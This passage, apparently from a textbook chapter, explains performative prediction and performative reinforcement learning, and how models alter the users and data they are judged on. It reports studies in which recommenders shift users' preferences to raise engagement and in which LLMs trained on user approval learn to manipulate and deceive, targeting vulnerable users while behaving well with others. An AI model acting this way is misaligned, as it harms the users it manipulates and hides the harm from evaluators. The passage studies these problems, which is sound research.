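The tutor's belief is now off by 0.17 on average, although its tables match the log exactly. An analyst who relied on those tables would also overrate the teaching. From a nod rate of 73 per cent, they would use the old observation table to infer that 88 per cent of students follow, when the true share is still 65 per cent. A larger log would not have helped, because the students in it had no reason to nod falsely.

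Whether this counts as a new world or as drift in the old one depends partly on how we define the hidden state. A larger model could include in that state whether a student has discovered that nodding ends explanations. Its tables could then stay fixed as more students made the discovery. But the learner could estimate those tables only from a log in which some students had discovered this, and students taught by a human who watched their faces might never have had a reason to discover it.

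People do adapt to algorithms in this way. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen (2024) built a music player and varied what participants knew about its recommendation algorithm and what they could gain by influencing it. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they tried to shape their recommendations outside the laboratory. Some ignored content they liked so that a platform would not show them too much of it.

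### Predictions that change their own outcomes

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. The model's performative risk is its expected loss $\ell$ on the data that it brings about:

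$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Ordinary retraining doesn't minimise this quantity. It fits each new model to the data that the previous one produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

For example, suppose a tutoring service tells students how many hours it expects them to practise each week, and they practise for 1 hour plus half the predicted number. A prediction of 1 leads to 1.5 hours of practice, and retraining then raises the prediction to 1.5, which leads to 1.75 hours. The error halves with each retraining, and the prediction approaches 2, where it is exactly right. The result depends on the response factor, which is how much the outcome changes for each unit of change in the prediction.

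| Response factor | Successive predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | Approaches 2 |
| 1.5 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 | Grows without limit |
| −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | Alternates for ever |

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{M}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit, $m$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $M$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the parameters or the data. For squared error, $m/M$ is 1, so the response factor must lie between −1 and 1. Each round then multiplies the distance from the final model by at most $\varepsilon M/m$.

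The condition rules out sudden jumps in behaviour. If the outcome is 1 when the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that jumps are common in practice because people often act only when a prediction passes a threshold. A tutor that advances whenever its belief exceeds 0.9 is an example.

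A single log isn't enough to estimate the response factor. If the service has only ever predicted 1 hour and students practised for 1.5, they might be responding to the prediction or might practise for 1.5 hours regardless. A second deployment with a prediction of 1.5 hours would distinguish the two. If practice rose to 1.75 hours, the factor would be 0.5, and the service could go straight to predicting 2 hours, assuming the response is linear.

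### Stable and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. The prediction of 2 hours is both, because it has no error. Stable and optimal models can differ when outcomes are partly random.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. For one choice of constants, the chance of heads is 0.6 plus a fifth of the predicted chance.

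| Model | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model exaggerates the chance of heads because this makes heads more likely, and a more biased coin is easier to predict. When a model makes predictions about people, it may likewise get the lowest error by making them more predictable instead of describing them accurately.

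Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together when the response is weak and the loss is strongly curved. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that stability is easier to certify than optimality and that the main algorithms for reaching it need only retraining.

The same framework also covers data that change even when people don't. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies it to language models trained repeatedly on human preferences, where a new reward model leads to a new policy, which gives raters new answers to compare. A small change in the reward can greatly change the best policy, so the condition for convergence generally fails in this setting, even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

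### Policies that change rewards and transitions

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends these ideas to sequences of decisions. Deploying a policy $\pi$ creates a world $M(\pi)$ with its own rewards and transition table. Let $V(\pi', M(\pi))$ be the value of policy $\pi'$ in that world. A policy $\pi$ is stable if it is a best response to the world it creates, meaning that $\pi' = \pi$ maximises $V(\pi', M(\pi))$ with $M(\pi)$ held fixed. An optimal policy maximises $V(\pi, M(\pi))$, which accounts for how changing the policy changes the world.

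The paper's example has one state and two actions, which could be drills and games in a tutoring program. Suppose students enjoy games more, and drills less, when drills are common. If a fraction $\theta$ of the exercises are drills, a drill earns a reward of $0.5 - 0.2\,\theta$ and a game earns $0.5 + 0.2\,\theta$. When a quarter of the exercises are drills, a drill earns 0.45 and a game 0.55, for an average of 0.525. A learner retrained on these rewards would switch entirely to games, which would then earn only 0.50. The all-games policy is stable, but it is worse than the original mixture.

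Changing transitions add another difficulty, because they alter which long-run patterns of behaviour are possible at all. Mandal and colleagues therefore optimise the discounted frequency of each combination of state and action, and subtract $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared frequencies. This penalty keeps the learner from changing its policy abruptly. Retraining converges to a stable point of the penalised problem if

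$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\beta)^4},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $\beta$ is the discount, and $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ limit how strongly rewards and transitions respond.

The required penalty can be very large. With two states, a discount of 0.9 and both limits equal to 0.01, $\lambda$ must exceed about 41,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a penalty of that size makes the learner spread its visits as evenly as it can, almost regardless of the rewards. The theorem shows that a strong enough penalty can stop the cycle of change, but not that the resulting policy is useful.

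Each round of retraining is also an offline learning problem, because the learner's only data on the changed environment comes from the policy it has just deployed. Mandal and colleagues therefore have to assume coverage in every round. Repeated data collection corrected policies' errors when the environment was fixed, but now it has to keep up with users who change between rounds.

People may also take time to adjust. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, model each new environment as depending on the previous one as well as on the policy, and combine data from several deployments. These methods all aim for stable policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead seeks the optimal policy.

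### Comparing models when users respond

Developers of language models often run a test like the fixed-history comparison, giving two models the same set of prompts. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows that this test and a live trial can rank the models differently even with unlimited data. In Li's example, all users begin with a routine request. They leave after an unusable answer, make another routine request after a usable but generic one, and try something difficult after an excellent one.

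| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable answers to routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Usable answers to difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Excellent answers to the first request | 10% | 80% |
| Second-round success on the old model's requests | 83.3% | 87.8% |
| Second-round success on each model's own requests | 83.3% | 72.2% |

The new model is at least as good as the old one on both kinds of request, but the old model scores higher in a live trial that counts usable answers. When both models receive the same second-round requests, the new model leads by 4.4 points. In the live trial, however, its excellent first answers raise the share of difficult requests from 11 to 89 per cent, which lowers its score by 15.6 points. Li proves that the two tests must rank the models the same way when the lead on the same requests is large enough compared with the shift in requests and the variation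 in the new model's performance across them.

Testing on a fixed set of prompts leaves out the model's effect on users, while a live trial can give a model a higher score for steering users towards easy requests. Li recommends reporting which tasks users attempt and how well the model does on each.

### Evidence from simulated users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) treat a user's preferences as part of a hidden state that recommendations can change. They trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated sessions, each with ten lists of recommended items and the user's choices. The network estimates a user's current preferences from the history and predicts how they would change under a new recommender.

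One study compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with others that used reinforcement learning to plan ahead. It scored each recommender's results against both the preferences users had at the time and the preferences they had started with.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 |
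| Planning ahead, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The second recommender gained engagement by moving users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. The penalty compared users' preferences with their initial ones and with those they would have developed under random recommendations. It removed most of the harm but moderately reduced engagement.

These results came from recommenders trained and evaluated with the true user dynamics. The model learned from the log estimated the planning recommender's score, measured by users' initial preferences, at 1.28. The true score was −0.08, so the model underestimated the harm, but it still ranked the penalised recommender higher. Carroll and colleagues (2022) deliberately built an environment in which changing users' preferences would increase a recommender's reward, so the simulation can't show how often real recommenders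 have that incentive.

Language models can learn similar behaviour. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, so an average over all users could easily miss the manipulation.

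### Experiments with people

Randomised experiments have found changes in what people say they want. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Among the 981 people analysed, the share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent.

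Everyone in that study used the chatbot, so the comparison between randomly assigned topics is more informative than the overall trend. The preference for AI rose by 11.6 points among people who discussed personal matters and by 9.5 points among those who chose their own topics, but fell by 1.2 points among those who discussed impersonal matters. Shi and colleagues measured stated preferences and did not track whom participants later turned to for support.

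In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a personal relationship. They randomly assigned versions of it to 2,028 British adults for four weeks. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the difference had narrowed to 4 points. But the relationship-seeking versions raised participants' desire for future AI companionship by 5.8 points.

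A reward model fitted to ratings from the first session would therefore overstate this advantage nearly threefold. Later ratings would correct this, but they would come from people whose wishes the conversational model had already changed. Short rating sessions would not reveal that change either, since a single conversation had no detectable effect on the wish for companionship a month later.

Effects on opinions vary more. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Turning the algorithm off didn't change attitudes, according to a summary by the University of St. Gallen. Earlier experiments that turned off the algorithm on Meta's platforms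 also found no political effects.

This asymmetry conflicts with the basic theory of Perdomo and colleagues, which assumes that a model produces the same distribution of data whenever it is deployed. On X, the effect of a chronological feed seems to depend on what users saw before. Rank and colleagues' framework of gradual change fits such a case better, and users may not behave as they did in the original log even if the old policy is restored.

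Other experiments found little or no change. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), conversations with a chatbot moved people's opinions by only 0.12 points more than reading fixed statements did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The chatbot's own stated position moved by 1.2 points. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games. Four weeks after the study, 65 people from each group answered a survey. In the chatbot group, 14 had kept using the chatbot for at least some time, compared with 40 in the other group who had kept playing the games.

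Lasting changes in behaviour don't always mean preferences have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary campaign to promote social good increased engagement even after the campaign ended. The evidence suggests that the recommender had learned from users' behaviour during the campaign and kept showing them different content. An analyst who looked only at engagement could wrongly conclude that the users themselves had changed.

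### Earlier or later preferences

If a policy changes what people want, someone has to decide which preferences should count as the reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight answers and finds a serious weakness in each. In one example, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He initially rates seeing them at −100, but one exposure makes him a believer, and he then rates it at +100. The table gives the total score for showing him such content at every step, with doing nothing scored as 0.

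| Preferences that define the reward | One step | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | −100 | −300 |
| Those held at each moment | −100 | +100 |
| Final | +100 | +300 |

Earlier preferences have the advantage that the policy hasn't yet influenced them. Under the other two standards, a recommender can get a high score by changing Bob instead of serving him. Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob if the reward used his preferences at each moment, but it isn't a general solution. Clickbait, for example, brings an immediate reward and loses the user's trust later, so a recommender that plans one step ahead would choose it.

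The argument for serving people's later preferences is that people learn. A student who dislikes difficult exercises may come to value them, and a tutor that served only the student's first wishes would prevent this. Serving earlier preferences can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues (2024) adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A policy that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one even though he hated it.

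A learner with a fixed log uses earlier preferences by default, because all its labels predate the new policy. This problem remains even if every label is accurate, unlike the bias that strain on raters can introduce within a log. Collecting fresh labels replaces the earlier preferences with later ones but doesn't settle which should count. Once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, his new labels favour more of them, and retraining on those labels would confirm the policy that converted him. Such a policy could be performatively stable because it had changed its users to suit it.

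Carroll and colleagues (2024) also propose a cautious rule that avoids choosing between a person's earlier and later preferences. A policy may influence people only if it does at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences they could come to hold. A tutor could therefore encourage difficult exercises if the student would approve both before and after. In Bob's case, and in many others where the preferences conflict, only inaction passes the test. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single definition of the best policy can resolve such conflicts, but note that people usually manage to help one another acceptably without one.
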